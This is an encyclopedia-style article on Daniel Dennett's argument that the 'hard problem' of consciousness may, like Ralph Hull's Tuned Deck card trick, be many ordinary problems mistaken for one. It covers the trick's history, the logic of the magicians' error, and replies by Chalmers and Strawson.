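# The Tuned Deck: Dennett's Card-Trick Argument Against the Hard Problem of Consciousness

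## Hull's card trick and the hard problem of consciousness

The Tuned Deck is a card routine by Ralph W. Hull (1883–1943), a magician from Crooksville, Ohio, who used it for years to fool other magicians. Hull found a card that a spectator had chosen, and repeated the trick as often as his audience liked. He switched between several ordinary methods, while the magicians looked for one secret behind all the performances.

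The American philosopher Daniel Dennett compared Hull's trick with a dispute about consciousness, the fact that people have experiences such as pain or the look of red. The Australian philosopher David Chalmers holds that science faces a special "hard problem" in explaining why such experiences exist at all. Dennett suspected that the name "hard problem" covers many separate problems that science can solve one at a time, much as the name "The Tuned Deck" covers several different tricks.

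### The trick and its secret

Magicians distinguish a trick's effect, which is what the audience thinks happened, from its method, which is how the performer did it. The effect of the Tuned Deck was simple. Hull announced that he had a new trick and had magically tuned a pack of cards, so that each card gave off vibrations that let him find it. He held the pack to his ear, riffled the edges and listened to the buzz. A spectator took a card, looked at it and put it back. Hull riffled and listened again, performed some more ritual and produced the card with a flourish. This account follows Dennett's *Explaining the "Magic" of Consciousness* (2003), which only approximates Hull's patter.

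Finding a chosen card is one of the most common effects in card magic, and the magicians who watched Hull knew many ways to do it, but his repeat performances baffled them. A second showing normally helps spectators, because they know what to expect and where to look. Hull challenged his fellow magicians to watch again and work out the trick. According to Dennett, some offered to buy the secret, but Hull refused to sell it.

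Hull's secret was to change his method whenever his audience blocked the one they suspected. Suppose he begins with a familiar method, A. An expert spectator suspects A and tests the idea at the next performance by awkwardly handling the cards in a way that would ruin it. Hull notices and uses another familiar method, B. The spectators confer, suspect B and block it, so Hull moves on to C. By this time they have ruled out A and no longer guard against it, so Hull can use it again. Dennett describes this continuing for dozens of repetitions, with Hull always ahead of the spectators' guesses.

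### Who Hull was, and how the secret reached print

Hull was an amateur for most of his life. The blog article *R.W. Hull* (2017), by a magic historian, recounts that in his twenties he toured with his own act on the Chautauqua and Lyceum circuits, which brought lectures and entertainment to American towns, and also played Coney Island. In a review of *The Complete Eye Openers plus Supreme Mental Discernment by R.W. Hull*, the magician Jamy Ian Swiss (2006) writes that Hull worked professionally for only six years before taking a job in his family's pottery business. He kept inventing tricks, and by one report he released 50 card effects for sale in 1934 alone. He therefore knew the methods his audience knew, and he could tell from the way a spectator misbehaved which method the spectator suspected.

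Hull's explanation of the Tuned Deck appeared in *Greater Magic*, an encyclopaedia for conjurors by John Northern Hilliard. Hilliard died in 1935, and Carl W. Jones and Jean Hugard edited his manuscripts and notes into the book, which came out in 1938. According to Magicref's catalogue entry, the publisher advertised and distributed it only within the conjuring world. This suited Hull, who wanted his "most cherished trick" to reach only people who ought to have it. The routine fills a chapter of about a dozen pages, with a two-page summary for performers. Six earlier chapters cover ways of locating a chosen card, which suggests how many methods Hull and his audience shared.

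Dennett tells the publication history a little differently, though the differences don't affect his argument. He cites the book as *Card Magic*, privately printed, and says that Hull gave Hilliard the account late in life. Hilliard wrote an introduction to the account before he died, so Hull was at most 52 when he gave it to him and had about eight years left to live.

### Hull's explanation and Dennett's

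The two men also disagree, more importantly, about what made the trick work. Hull credited the routine, a combination of well-known principles that he arranged so that each performance disproved one or more of the spectator's ideas about the method, until the spectator gave up. He said of the magicians who failed that "the boys have all looked for something too hard". *R.W. Hull* notes that the printed explanation contains six methods of locating the card, each of which seems to show that Hull had not used the one before.

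Dennett argues that the whole trick lies in the word "The" in its name. On his account, the trick was over once Hull had announced "The Tuned Deck", and the vibrations and buzzing only filled time, because the audience had already accepted that there was one thing to explain.

This appears to be Dennett's own reading. In the passages he quotes, Hull says nothing about the definite article, and Dennett offers no testimony from anyone who watched. Hilliard even discloses in the first sentence of his introduction that the Tuned Deck is a "series" of card feats, and Dennett quotes that sentence (with "tricks" for "feats"). Hull's live audience did not have Hilliard's wording, and Dennett may well be right about how the name affected them. But his reading is a conjecture about their psychology, and Hull's remark about the routine would explain their failure even if he had never given the trick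 a name.

Swiss also makes the routine sound more organised than Dennett does. Dennett calls it a "grab bag" of different tricks, from which Hull could always pull something. Swiss describes a six-phase routine that makes subtle use of a key card, a standard aid for keeping track of a chosen card. He does not say how many of the phases depend on the key card, but it might have been part of the answer for a magician who asked what the performances had in common.

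A list of the six methods would not quite explain the Tuned Deck, because it leaves out their order, the shared aid, and Hull's skill at reading his audience. Someone who had mastered all six methods but used them in the wrong order would soon have been caught. The missing elements are as ordinary as the methods themselves, and explaining them requires no new principle of magic.

### The logical slip

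The magicians who watched Hull were testing hypotheses. Each test was sensible, but they made a mistake when they combined the results. A table of four invented performances, with three methods instead of Hull's six, shows the mistake. Neither Hull nor Dennett draws up such a table.

| Performance | Method the spectators block | Method Hull uses | Theory the performance refutes |
|---|---|---|---|
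| 1 | None | A | None |
| 2 | A | B | "He always uses A" |
| 3 | B | C | "He always uses B" |
| 4 | C | A | "He always uses C" |

After the fourth performance, the spectators have shown that Hull doesn't use the same known method every time. They conclude that he has a method they don't know. But he could have done each performance with a known method by switching between them. At the second performance they had blocked only A, so he could have used B or C. He could have used A or C at the third and A or B at the fourth.

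What the spectators have established is that each method fails somewhere. What they need, to show that some performance required an unknown method, is that somewhere every method fails. The first statement does not entail the second. In symbols, let W(m, p) mean that known method m could have worked at performance p. The evidence supports

∀m ∃p ¬W(m, p),

which reads "for every method there is a performance at which it could not have worked". The conclusion requires

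∃p ∀m ¬W(m, p),

or "there is a performance at which no known method could have worked". Logicians call this exchange a quantifier shift. It is easy to see through in other settings: every player in a football squad may miss a match during the season without there being any match that the whole squad missed.

The inference would be valid with the added premise that Hull used the same method every time. A method that could not have worked at one performance would then not be his method at any of them, and three failures would eliminate A, B and C for good. The magicians' error can therefore be described either as invalid reasoning or as valid reasoning from a false premise that they had not noticed. The second description is kinder to them and probably closer to the truth. *Michael Close Essay*, a discussion on the forum of the magic magazine *Genii*, lists assumptions that spectators commonly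 make without noticing. One is that a repeated trick uses a repeated method, and the example given is the Tuned Deck. Dennett's point about the word "The" may explain where the magicians got this premise.

A better test would have been to block A, B and C during a single performance. If Hull had still found the card, and not by luck, the spectators could justifiably have inferred that he used another method. This test would have been hard to arrange, because they would have had to block six methods at once while Hull controlled the conditions.

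The table shows that the magicians' conclusion did not follow, but not that it was false. A performer with one new method, D, that none of the spectators' obstructions affected would have produced the same record, with the card found four times and A, B and C each blocked once. Someone who knew only the record could prefer the many-methods explanation because it requires only methods that magicians already had. Hull settled the matter by explaining how he did the trick.

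### Experiments on false solutions

Psychologists have tested whether a wrong idea about a trick can keep people from finding the right one. In *Magicians fix your mind* (Thomas and Didierjean, 2016), participants chose freely from six face-down cards, and the magician then revealed that he had predicted their choice. The secret was that all six cards were the same. Participants who had heard beforehand that the magician could influence them with his gestures found the secret less often than the others, but most of them found it once they learned that the gesture theory was wrong. Hull's magicians, by contrast, discarded one theory after another without getting any closer to the answer.

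A later experiment comes closer. Thomas, Didierjean and Kuhn (2018), in *It is magic! How impossible solutions prevent the discovery of obvious ones?*, showed a live trick to 120 students, one at a time. The magician placed the queen of clubs on top of the pack and then produced a queen of clubs from his back pocket. He had simply put a duplicate there in advance. Each student saw one of three versions, with 40 students to a version:

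- In the first, the magician clumsily pretended to hide the card in his palm before reaching into his pocket. This was the false solution, and 82.5% of the students fell for it.
- In the second, he showed his hand empty and made no suspicious move. Here 87.5% of the students worked out that there was a duplicate.
- In the third, he made the suspicious move, stopped, and opened his hand to show that it held nothing. Only 60% worked out the duplicate.

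The second and third versions differed in little except that the third group briefly considered a wrong idea and then watched the magician refute it. This reduced the number of correct answers by 11 out of 40, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p < .01). The students who failed had mostly abandoned the idea of a palmed card. Only one of the 40 still proposed it, and ten said they did not know how the trick worked, compared with four in the second group.

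Thomas and colleagues suggest that the students kept an assumption from the refuted idea. A student who pictures a card hidden in the palm imagines one queen moving from the pack to the pocket. When the palm turns out to be empty, the student looks for another way that queen could have travelled and never asks whether there were two. The experiment did not measure what the students were assuming, so this remains a hypothesis. If it is right, the students closely resemble Hull's magicians, who gave up each theory of the Tuned Deck but kept the assumption, common to all of them, that there was one method to find.

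The experiment does not show that this is what happened in Hull's audience. Its participants were students who saw the trick once, and the trick had a single secret. Even in the worst condition, most of the participants who had to get past the false solution did so. By contrast, Hull said that to the best of his knowledge, not one of hundreds of magicians and amateurs had figured out his trick, but this was his own estimate and nobody can check it now.

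It is also unclear whether experts behave like students. Thomas and colleagues cite work on chess masters by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, which shows at least that experts can fixate too. The masters found a familiar five-move checkmate and missed a shorter, unfamiliar one, and their eyes kept returning to the familiar solution while they said they were looking for another. Hull's magicians made the opposite mistake when they abandoned the familiar explanation, which was correct, and looked for a new one that did not exist.

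Research on repetition helps to explain why the magicians trusted their tests. In the experiment in *Never Repeat the Same Trick Twice* (2018), people watched the same tricks up to three times, with the method unchanged. For tricks that relied on misdirecting attention, the share of viewers who found the secret rose quickly. After the third showing, at least 42% had solved each trick in the comparison group, which included the misdirection tricks, but no more than 19% had solved any of the tricks that exploit the way the visual system fills in the hidden parts of objects. So watching again is usually a good way to catch a magician who keeps to one method. Hull's audience relied on this strategy, but he changed his method from one showing to the next. None of these experiments involved such a change.

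### The easy problems and the hard problem

Chalmers named the hard problem in the mid-1990s. He defines it by contrast with what he calls the easy problems, which all concern functions. The function of a state or process is its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes in turn, including behaviour and reports. The easy problems include explaining how people tell stimuli apart, integrate information, monitor their own inner states and report on them. A functional explanation shows how a mechanism performs a function. A functional explanation of pain would trace how an injury to the finger makes the hand pull back, draws attention to the wound and leads the person to complain.

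The hard problem of consciousness is to explain why experience accompanies the performance of a function. Chalmers argues in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* (1997) that this question remains for every function that science explains. He says that he mainly supplied a catchy name for a difficulty that everyone had already recognised.

Dennett (1942–2024) denied that the further question exists. He expected the easy problems to take a great deal of work, but thought that once the functions were explained, nothing about consciousness would be left to explain. Chalmers calls this position type-A materialism. Type-B materialists agree with Chalmers that experience is a distinct thing to explain, but hold that it is physical. Chalmers thinks that if nothing more basic explains experience, science will have to accept it as irreducible, as it does space and time.

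## Dennett's argument from the card trick

Dennett presented the Tuned Deck as the last step of a lecture on stage magic and the brain. The 2003 journal article is an edited version of the talk he gave at the Hungarian Academy of Sciences in Budapest in June 2002. An earlier version comes from a symposium in Milan in November 2001. Dennett (2005), in *Sweet Dreams*, therefore cites the essay as a 2001 work, but the Milan proceedings did not come out until December 2002. Tufts University's list of his papers, *Publications*, has no entry for the essay before 2003.

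Chapter 3 of *Sweet Dreams* is a longer version. Dennett also told the story in a film, listed at 56 minutes in *Dennett's Popular Lecture Series* (2007), and again in his book *Intuition Pumps* (2013). In the book, the story leads into a discussion of the felt qualities of experience, according to the blog post *Daniel Dennett, disqualifying qualia, softening up the hard problem, fullness of vacuity*.

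Dennett had distrusted Chalmers's distinction for years before he made the card-trick argument. In *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness*, his 1996 reply to Chalmers, he called it "a major misdirector of attention, an illusion-generator". In *Two Problems for Neuroscience*, an abstract for a December 2000 talk, he described the hard problem as two solvable problems that people had mistaken for one. The first was how neurons that know nothing about cities or mountains can combine to produce thoughts about them, and the second was how a theory can account for the person who has the thoughts. By the time he compared the hard problem to Hull's deck, he had replaced the two problems with a "large bag of tricks".

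### Real magic and the Indian Rope Trick

The lecture begins with a remark by Lee Siegel, who wrote a book about conjuring in India. When Siegel mentioned the book, people asked whether it was about real magic, by which they meant miracles. He told them it was about conjuring tricks, and observed that, in their odd use of the word "real", "the magic that is real, that can actually be done, is not real magic".

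Dennett thinks that many people use the word "consciousness" in the same way. When someone explains how the brain produces an effect, these people feel that the explanation must be about something less than real consciousness. He quotes the writer Robert Wright, who said that the more Dennett explained his view, the more convinced Wright became that Dennett really meant that consciousness doesn't exist. People who reserve the word for what nobody can explain will reject every explanation, so their disappointment is weak evidence that an explanation has failed. But this doesn't show that Wright was reasoning that way. He may have had something specific in mind that Dennett had left out.

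Dennett's next example is the Indian Rope Trick. In the legend, a magician throws a rope into the air and it stays up. A boy climbs it and vanishes, and the magician climbs after him with a knife. Pieces of the boy fall to the ground, the magician comes down and puts them in a basket, and the boy jumps out whole. In 1875 Lord Northbrook offered £10,000 to anyone who could do this, and in the 1930s the *Times of India* offered 10,000 rupees. Nobody ever collected either prize. Dennett concludes that the trick is probably an urban legend, although many people have believed that they, or a relative or friend, saw it.

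He then asks what it would take to perform the rope trick. A magician who performs the trick of sawing a woman in half only makes the audience believe he has done it, so perhaps making people believe they saw the rope trick would be enough. Yet most people would call it cheating if the magician hypnotised the audience and described the event to them, bribed them to say they had seen it, or sent a television network a computer-generated video. Dennett doesn't find a clear rule that separates these methods from smoke and mirrors, though he doesn't need one for show business.

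The question matters more in brain science. To explain the rope trick, it is enough to explain why people believe they saw a rope stand up by itself, without finding out how a rope could do so. Dennett wants to know how much of what people report about consciousness can be explained in the same way.

### Déjà vu

Déjà vu is the feeling of having already lived through what is happening now. Some people have taken it as a sign of a past life or of precognition. Dennett offers two simpler explanations. Both assume that the brain has a familiarity detector, a mechanism that separates new signals from ones that match a stored trace.

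The first develops a suggestion by the French psychologist Pierre Janet:

1. The visual system sends its signals to the detector along two channels, A and B.
2. Now and then the signal in B arrives a few milliseconds late.
3. The signal in A has by then registered as new and left a trace.
4. The signal in B matches this trace, so the detector classes the scene as familiar.

The second explanation needs only one channel. A dead neuron, a chemical imbalance or fatigue sets off the detector even though the scene matches nothing.

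In the first model, the brain has received the scene before, milliseconds earlier, and in the second it has not. The person can't tell the difference because both faults produce the same conviction. Researchers would have to examine the brain to find out which model is right, if either is.

Dennett's two models of déjà vu are only sketches. He cites evidence that the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, sorts new signals from familiar ones, but he has none that either fault causes déjà vu. The models only have to be possible for his purpose, which is to show how someone could be certain of an effect and know nothing about the method. He doesn't discuss the possibility that a late signal might cause some episodes and a false alarm others. In that case, "déjà vu" would be one name for two mechanisms, as "The Tuned Deck" was a name for several.

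Dennett says in the film that once the detector has gone off and had its effects on memory, mood and speech, nothing more has to happen for déjà vu to occur. Neither diagram contains an argument against the view that the feeling of familiarity is a further fact.

### Bellotto's painting

In an art museum in Raleigh, North Carolina, Dennett once saw Bernardo Bellotto's view of Dresden from across the room and took it for a Canaletto. Small figures were crossing a sunlit bridge, and he walked closer to enjoy their clothes and carriages. Up close, the figures were simple blobs of paint. He gasped, because he could have sworn he had seen the details.

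One explanation is that his brain had painted in the missing arms, hats and buckles somewhere in its own map of the scene. Dennett thinks this almost certainly did not happen. On his account, the blobs led his brain to expect detail, and it did not need to produce a picture as well.

His surprise is good evidence that he expected more detail. It is weaker evidence that his brain had drawn none of it, since he would have been just as surprised if his brain had drawn the detail as well as expecting it. *The Magic of Consciousness*, a study guide to the film, adds the argument that the brain probably uses no more energy than it must to produce a judgement. The guide also says that the brain does sometimes represent missing parts, such as the edges that people see in an incomplete drawing of a cube. So Dennett can't rule out filling in in general, but he can say that people don't know by introspection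 when it occurs.

The film applies the idea to an afterimage of the American flag, in which viewers see red stripes. Dennett points out that there is no red stripe on the screen, on the retina or in the visual cortex. He suggests that some of the brain events that a real red stripe would cause are occurring without one, and that they make the viewer believe there is a stripe.

### Reports as data, and the missing audience

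Dennett calls his approach to all these cases heterophenomenology. The researcher treats people's sincere reports of experience as data to explain, without assuming that they are true. The researcher collects what people say, works out what they believe about their own experience, and describes the world as it seems to them. The researcher then tries to explain why they hold these beliefs, some of which may turn out to be correct.

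Dennett says that psychologists have worked like this for about a century, and *Sweet Dreams* gives an example. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of line drawings and asked whether they depicted the same object from different angles. Most said they rotated one of the figures in their imagination. The time they took rose steadily with the angle between the drawings, and practised subjects managed about 60 degrees a second. The timing fitted their reports, but the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn and others explained it differently, and the dispute led to many more experiments. Dennett remarks that nobody would have needed the experiments if the reports had settled the matter.

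In terms of stage magic, a scientist has to explain what the audience thinks happened. But this seems to leave a conscious audience inside the head. Dennett calls the imaginary place where this audience watches the show the Cartesian Theater, after Descartes, and argues that a theory of consciousness must get rid of it. A theory that includes a conscious inner spectator leaves that spectator's consciousness unexplained. In the film he compares this to explaining the colour red by saying that red things contain tiny red particles.

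Dennett therefore divides the spectator's work among many parts of the brain, none of them conscious. In *Are we Explaining Consciousness Yet?* (2000), he describes the result as "fame in the brain". Many processes compete to influence memory, speech and action, and the contents that win are the conscious ones. Winning doesn't give them some further quality. In his example, a novelist is due to appear on the cover of *Time* and on Oprah Winfrey's show when an earthquake destroys San Francisco and dominates the news. The novelist has everything that normally leads to fame, but he does not become famous because he never gets the attention that fame consists of. Dennett thinks that consciousness likewise consists of its effects.

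Dennett admits that people will dislike his picture of the conscious mind, which he thinks should look like an abandoned factory with the machinery running and nobody inside. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that if a community of computers lived in his head, somebody had better be in charge, "and, by God, it had better be me". Dennett treats the hard problem as the same complaint, that a theory without an inner subject has missed the point.

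The regress is a good reason not to explain consciousness by positing a conscious spectator, but Chalmers's question doesn't assume one. He asks why experience accompanies the performance of functions.

### The argument about Chalmers

Dennett then introduces Hull's deck. He says that he won't try to use rational argument to dislodge a conviction that is beyond reason, and offers "a disturbing parallel" instead. He doesn't number his steps, but they can be set out as follows, where the "residue" is whatever is supposed to remain unexplained about consciousness once scientists have solved every easy problem.

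1. Chalmers has given one name, "the hard problem", to what he takes to be a single problem about this residue.
2. The easy problems are many, and each has a mundane solution that cognitive science can find with much effort.
3. A single name can make people look for one secret where there are several ordinary ones, as "The Tuned Deck" did.
4. People are also bad at keeping count of what consciousness does and how much of it they can explain.
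5. The apparent residue may therefore come from an "error of arithmetic", and the hard problem may be nothing more than the easy problems together.

The fourth premise covers two different errors. Suppose consciousness has ten effects and scientists have explained all ten. Someone who believes there are eleven will think one is left over. So will someone who counts the ten effects correctly but notices only nine of the explanations. Dennett mentions both errors, saying that people tend to inflate their list of "known effects" and that existing explanations may already cover the residue without anyone realising it.

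His 2000 paper suggests why the count is so difficult. Every experience has more effects than anyone could list. A shade of yellow may alarm a woman because a yellow car once crashed into her, and a faint smell may relax someone slightly because it recalls a childhood meal. Any list will therefore leave something out, and one might call the remainder "qualia", the philosophers' word for the felt qualities of experience. Dennett does not object to qualia in that sense, since they are just more effects. Philosophers can also define qualia as properties that are independent of all causes and effects. No functional explanation could ever account for such properties, but he sees no reason to believe that they exist. He compares people who believe in them to Americans who accept that yen are worth only what they can buy, but feel that a dollar has some value of its own.

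Dennett says he cannot prove that there is no hard problem, and that Chalmers cannot prove that there is one. In the film he says he wants to suggest, without claiming to prove, that Chalmers is innocently playing a trick on himself and others. The second premise is partly a forecast, since cognitive science has not solved all the easy problems. The parallel is also incomplete because nobody in the case of consciousness corresponds to Hull, who knew every method and eventually explained them.

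Elsewhere in the lecture Dennett calls the hard problem "simply a mistake". The parallel with the card trick cannot establish that, but it does weaken one kind of evidence. If people would feel that something was left over whether or not anything was, the feeling alone is a poor reason to believe that anything is left over. How much this matters depends on whether Chalmers has other reasons to believe it.

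### Did the effect happen?

Dennett presents his examples as a series that leads up to the Tuned Deck, but they don't all have the same structure.

| Example | What people believe | What happened, on Dennett's account |
|---|---|---|
| Rope trick | A magician cut up a boy and restored him | Probably nothing of the kind |
| Déjà vu | They have lived through this moment in the past | A familiarity detector went off |
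| Bellotto's painting | They saw fine detail from across the room | The brain formed an expectation of detail |
| Tuned Deck | Hull found the card each time by one secret method | Hull found the card each time by several methods |

The boy did not come back to life, and Bellotto's figures had no buckles. But Hull did find the card, as his audience believed, though they were wrong about how he did it.

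The difference between the two tricks matters for consciousness. If a toothache is like the rope trick, the sufferer believes that the pain has an awful quality beyond everything it does, but no such quality exists, and scientists have to explain only the belief. This is illusionism, the view that experience seems to have special non-functional properties but does not. If the toothache is like the Tuned Deck, its awfulness is real and consists of many ordinary processes, such as the alarm, the loss of concentration and the urge to make it stop. Of the two errors of arithmetic, the rope trick illustrates counting an extra effect, and the Tuned Deck illustrates overlooking explanations that people already have.

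Dennett usually says that consciousness is real. When the novelist Jane Smiley wrote that he denied human consciousness, he replied in *Sweet Dreams* that he maintained only that "it is not what people often think it is". In the same chapter, he describes an elderly relative with advanced Parkinson's disease who could not speak and could barely move. Visitors doubted whether the man was conscious, but the corners of his mouth turned up when someone slipped a pun into the conversation. Dennett took this as conclusive evidence that the man was conscious, which implies that Dennett thinks consciousness exists. In Big Think's *Daniel Dennett Explains Consciousness and Free Will*, he calls consciousness both "astonishingly wonderful" and "a bunch of tricks".

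Dennett was also an illusionist. The Tufts University list includes his papers "Illusionism as the Obvious Default Theory of Consciousness" (2016) and "Welcome to Strong Illusionism" (2019). *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, an announcement of his lectures, says in one sentence that a bag of physical tricks makes consciousness possible and that these tricks fool us into thinking experience has properties it lacks. The two ideas are compatible if consciousness is real and consists of many processes, and the illusion is the belief that there is something more to it. The Tuned Deck fits this combination better than the rope trick does, because Hull really found the cards but never tuned them.

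### The exchange with Strawson

The British philosopher Galen Strawson thought the combination amounted to denying consciousness. In "The Consciousness Deniers", published in March 2018 on the website of *The New York Review of Books*, he argued that if Dennett was right, nobody had ever really suffered. Dennett replied in a letter that "of course, consciousness exists; it just isn't what most people think it is". He wrote that the illusion concerned only qualia, the fundamental properties that people suppose they are directly acquainted with.

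Dennett returned to stage magic to defend his approach. When people report seeing a magician saw a woman in half, it is sensible to try mundane explanations before turning to time travel or quantum entanglement. He also denied that having an experience reveals its nature. People with cancer know something important about how the disease seems to them, but they don't learn what cancer is by having it.

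Strawson's main objection is that an illusion of experience can't be like other illusions. A woman can seem to be in two halves when she is whole, but if someone seems to be in pain, Strawson argues, it already hurts, so "to seem to have qualia is necessarily already to have qualia". Strawson quotes Dennett's answer from a 2007 paper: "There are no real seemings." On that view, when it seems to people that they have qualia, they are making a judgement that is about qualia only in the way that a novel is about its characters. John Updike's Rabbit Angstrom, for example, seems like a real person to readers but doesn't exist.

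Strawson also quotes Dennett as saying in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) that "We're all zombies". In philosophy a zombie is an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experience. Strawson concludes that a zombie could have Dennett's kind of consciousness, which therefore isn't consciousness in the ordinary sense. Dennett had warned in a footnote against quoting the sentence out of context. In his 2000 paper he dismisses the zombie as a chimera, because he thinks a being with all of a person's functions would lack nothing the person has.

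Dennett's statements support the interpretation that he thinks consciousness is real and has parts, and that anything beyond those parts is an illusion. Strawson does not dispute that Dennett accepts the functions, but he objects to Dennett calling them consciousness. They disagree about more than a word, because Strawson thinks that Dennett rejects the hurt of a pain. Dennett would say that the hurt is real and belongs with the functions. Hull's audience did not disagree in this way about the effect of his trick, since everyone could see that he had found the card.

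## The comparison with life, and Chalmers's reply

Dennett compared consciousness with life several years before he compared it with a card trick. In his 1996 reply to Chalmers, he imagined a vitalist, someone who believes that living things contain something beyond physics and chemistry. The vitalist tells a group of molecular biologists that they will explain reproduction, growth, metabolism and self-repair, perhaps in another century or so. The vitalist calls these the easy problems of life and "life itself" the hard problem, claiming to be able to imagine something that does all these things but isn't alive.

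Dennett thinks the vitalist can't really imagine a thing that grows, repairs itself and reproduces but isn't alive. Once biologists had explained how it does these things, they would have no further fact to look for. He sees no difference between the vitalist's question and Chalmers's.

The same paper draws two more parallels. In one, an imaginary neuroscientist called Crock announces that he has explained vision, apart from perception. Dennett says brain scientists used to make this mistake when they thought the eyes sent a picture to a screen in the brain, where the work of understanding it could begin. In fact that work begins at the retina, and perception is not a separate task left for the end. The other parallel is "cutism", the proposal that physicists should treat cuteness as a fundamental property, like mass and charge, because some things are plainly cute.

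### What there was to explain

Chalmers replied in 1997, four years before Dennett gave the Milan version of his card-trick lecture. Chalmers doesn't appear to have answered the card trick. His web page of short replies, which he maintained until about 2005, lists Dennett's 1996 paper and a 2001 lecture, but not the card-trick essay. *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (Chalmers, 2018) cites five of Dennett's works, but not that essay. One blogger responded to the trick directly in *Daniel Dennett, disqualifying qualia, softening up the hard problem, fullness of vacuity*, and called it "an argument from vacuity".

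Still, Chalmers directed his 1997 reply at the whole family of analogies, so it can also be applied to Hull. He first asks what needed explaining in each case. With life, it was how a system organises itself, adapts and reproduces. These are all functions, and he can think of no other plausible property that needed explaining. Real vitalists, he says, doubted that a mere physical system could perform these functions. They did not ask why life accompanied the functions, which is why Dennett had to invent a vitalist who did.

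He treats heat the same way. The philosopher Patricia Churchland had suggested that someone might once have felt that physics left something out of its account of heat. Heat expands metals, starts fires and passes from one body to another, and it also feels hot. The molecular theory explains all of this except the feeling. Physicists could reasonably leave the feeling to a later theory of the mind, but people developing a theory of consciousness can't leave it to another theory.

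The philosopher Paul Churchland had made similar arguments about light. One of them involves a universe that is physically like ours but completely dark. Chalmers can make sense of this only as a universe in which light travels as usual but nobody has the experience of seeing. The example therefore gets its plausibility from consciousness, so it can't show that the problem of consciousness is an illusion.

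The historical part of the reply is open to dispute. Lord Kelvin, who believed in a vital principle, thought that animals could direct the movements of particles inside their bodies. His concern with what living things can do fits Chalmers's account. So does Dennett's own paper, which says that vitalists at least had a project of accounting for reproduction, metabolism and self-repair, and that vitalism "fell flat" when biologists explained these in other ways. But Garrett (2006), in *What the History of Vitalism Teaches Us About Consciousness*, disagrees with Chalmers and argues that the analogy has merit.

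Dennett's point doesn't depend on whether such a vitalist ever lived. Chalmers agrees that the imaginary vitalist makes a conceptual mistake, and Dennett asks why Chalmers isn't making the same one. Chalmers answers that people know external objects only through their structure and what they do, but also have access to their own experience. Earp, in *I can’t get no (epistemic) satisfaction*, defends Chalmers against the 1996 paper and argues that the hard problem is different in kind from the easy ones.

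### How the card trick differs

Hull's audience agreed that what needed explaining was how he found the card. Finding a card is a function, so on Chalmers's account explaining the Tuned Deck is the same kind of problem as explaining life or heat.

Hull could also give a complete explanation. If he described the method he used at each performance, down to every movement of his hands, nobody could accept the whole account and still wonder whether he found the card. Chalmers says the same about genes. Anyone who knows how DNA stores and transmits hereditary characteristics, and who understands the word "gene", can work out that DNA does the job of genes. But he thinks nobody could work out from a description of a brain that its owner has experiences. Dennett disagrees, but Hull's trick can't show who is right because nobody was asking Hull to explain an experience.

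The only reason to believe in the magical vibrations was that they might explain how Hull found the card. Once he has explained the trick, a spectator who still asks about the tuning has no reason to believe in it. Dennett thinks the residue of consciousness deserves the same treatment, and he asks Chalmers for independent evidence of it. Chalmers answers that he regards experience as one of the things that need explaining, not as something he postulates to explain something else. He asks in turn what independent evidence physicists have for space and time, since all their evidence is already spatial and temporal.

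The magicians also inferred an unknown method from the failure of their guesses. Chalmers would be making a similar mistake if he argued that scientists have tried many theories of consciousness and none has worked. But he says that "we don't know" and "I can't imagine" play no part in his argument. He gives the example of sensorimotor integration, in which the brain combines information from several senses to control movement. Scientists don't know much about how this works, but they know that finding the mechanism would explain it. With experience, he thinks, the question would remain after they had found every mechanism. His reasoning can be set out in four steps:

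1. Physical theories describe structures and how they change over time.
2. From such descriptions one can derive only more structure and function.
3. Experience is something more than structure and function.
4. Therefore no physical theory explains experience without a further principle to connect them.

This argument covers every possible mechanism at once, so it does not contain the magicians' quantifier shift. Dennett has to reject a premise, and he rejects the third. With the "error of arithmetic" in his lecture, he suggests why people might believe that premise even if it is false.

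The suggestion fits Chalmers's own belief poorly. Someone who miscounts the easy problems ends up with one item too many. But Chalmers thinks that memory, attention and the other items each have a functional side and an experiential side. He therefore raises the hard problem about every item instead of adding it to the end of the list, and a recount would not remove it. Dennett could reply that people make the same mistake with each item.

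The history is also awkward for Dennett, who thinks that Hull's trick lay in its name. People were puzzled about consciousness long before Chalmers named the hard problem. Leibniz, whose example Dennett mentions in *Sweet Dreams*, imagined walking through a thinking machine as if it were a mill and finding only parts that push one another. Perhaps the older word "consciousness" misled people as Hull's title did, but in that case the confusion did not start with Chalmers.

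### Taking the functions away

In his 1996 paper, Dennett begins his argument against the third premise by listing what impresses him about his own consciousness, including his delights and dismays, his sinking feelings of foreboding, the fantasies he can conjure up and the memories that move him to tears. He regards all of these as functions or as dispositions to perform them. Once they are taken away, he says, "there is nothing left for you to wonder about". Some people would still be convinced that something remained, but in his view it would have no power to delight or annoy anyone.

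Chalmers replies that the list omits the most obvious items, such as the visual field and the experience of emotion. He also doubts that a feeling of foreboding is purely a function. Following Gregg Rosenberg, he objects to the form of the argument as well. Colours have hue, saturation and brightness. Taking away the hue perhaps leaves nothing significant, but that doesn't make colour the same thing as hue. Experience might depend on functions in the same way without consisting of them. This is a fair objection to the subtraction argument, which shows at most that experience needs the functions.

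Dennett makes a better argument in *Sweet Dreams*. The psychologist Stephen Palmer had accepted that the felt quality of a person's experience might change so slowly that the person never noticed. Dennett concludes that people have access only to the differences they can detect, not to the qualities themselves, and that detecting a difference is a function experimenters can study. He concedes that undetectable qualities may exist, but says scientists would have to find out about them indirectly, from the outside.

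Chalmers had considered a similar idea in 1997. He denied that people have access only to functions, and thought Dennett would beg the question by assuming that they do. The argument from slow change doesn't simply assume this, though. Anyone who claims to know the intrinsic look of red has to explain how they would know if it had changed since last year. But a person can miss a gradual change and still know something about the present. Someone in a slowly warming room may not notice the change, yet can tell that the room is now warm.

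Chalmers's argument also does not depend on people reporting their experiences accurately. On his page of replies, he says that even if such reports were infallible, explaining them would not explain the experiences. Dennett's examples of déjà vu and Bellotto's painting show that people can be wrong about what is happening in their heads, which Chalmers can accept without giving up his main claim.

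### Who has to prove what

Dennett and Chalmers accuse each other of arguing in a circle. Dennett says that Chalmers's only evidence for experience as a fundamental feature of the world is his own belief in it. Chalmers says that Dennett looks at himself from the outside, where he is bound to find mainly reactions and abilities, and then declares that nothing else needs explaining.

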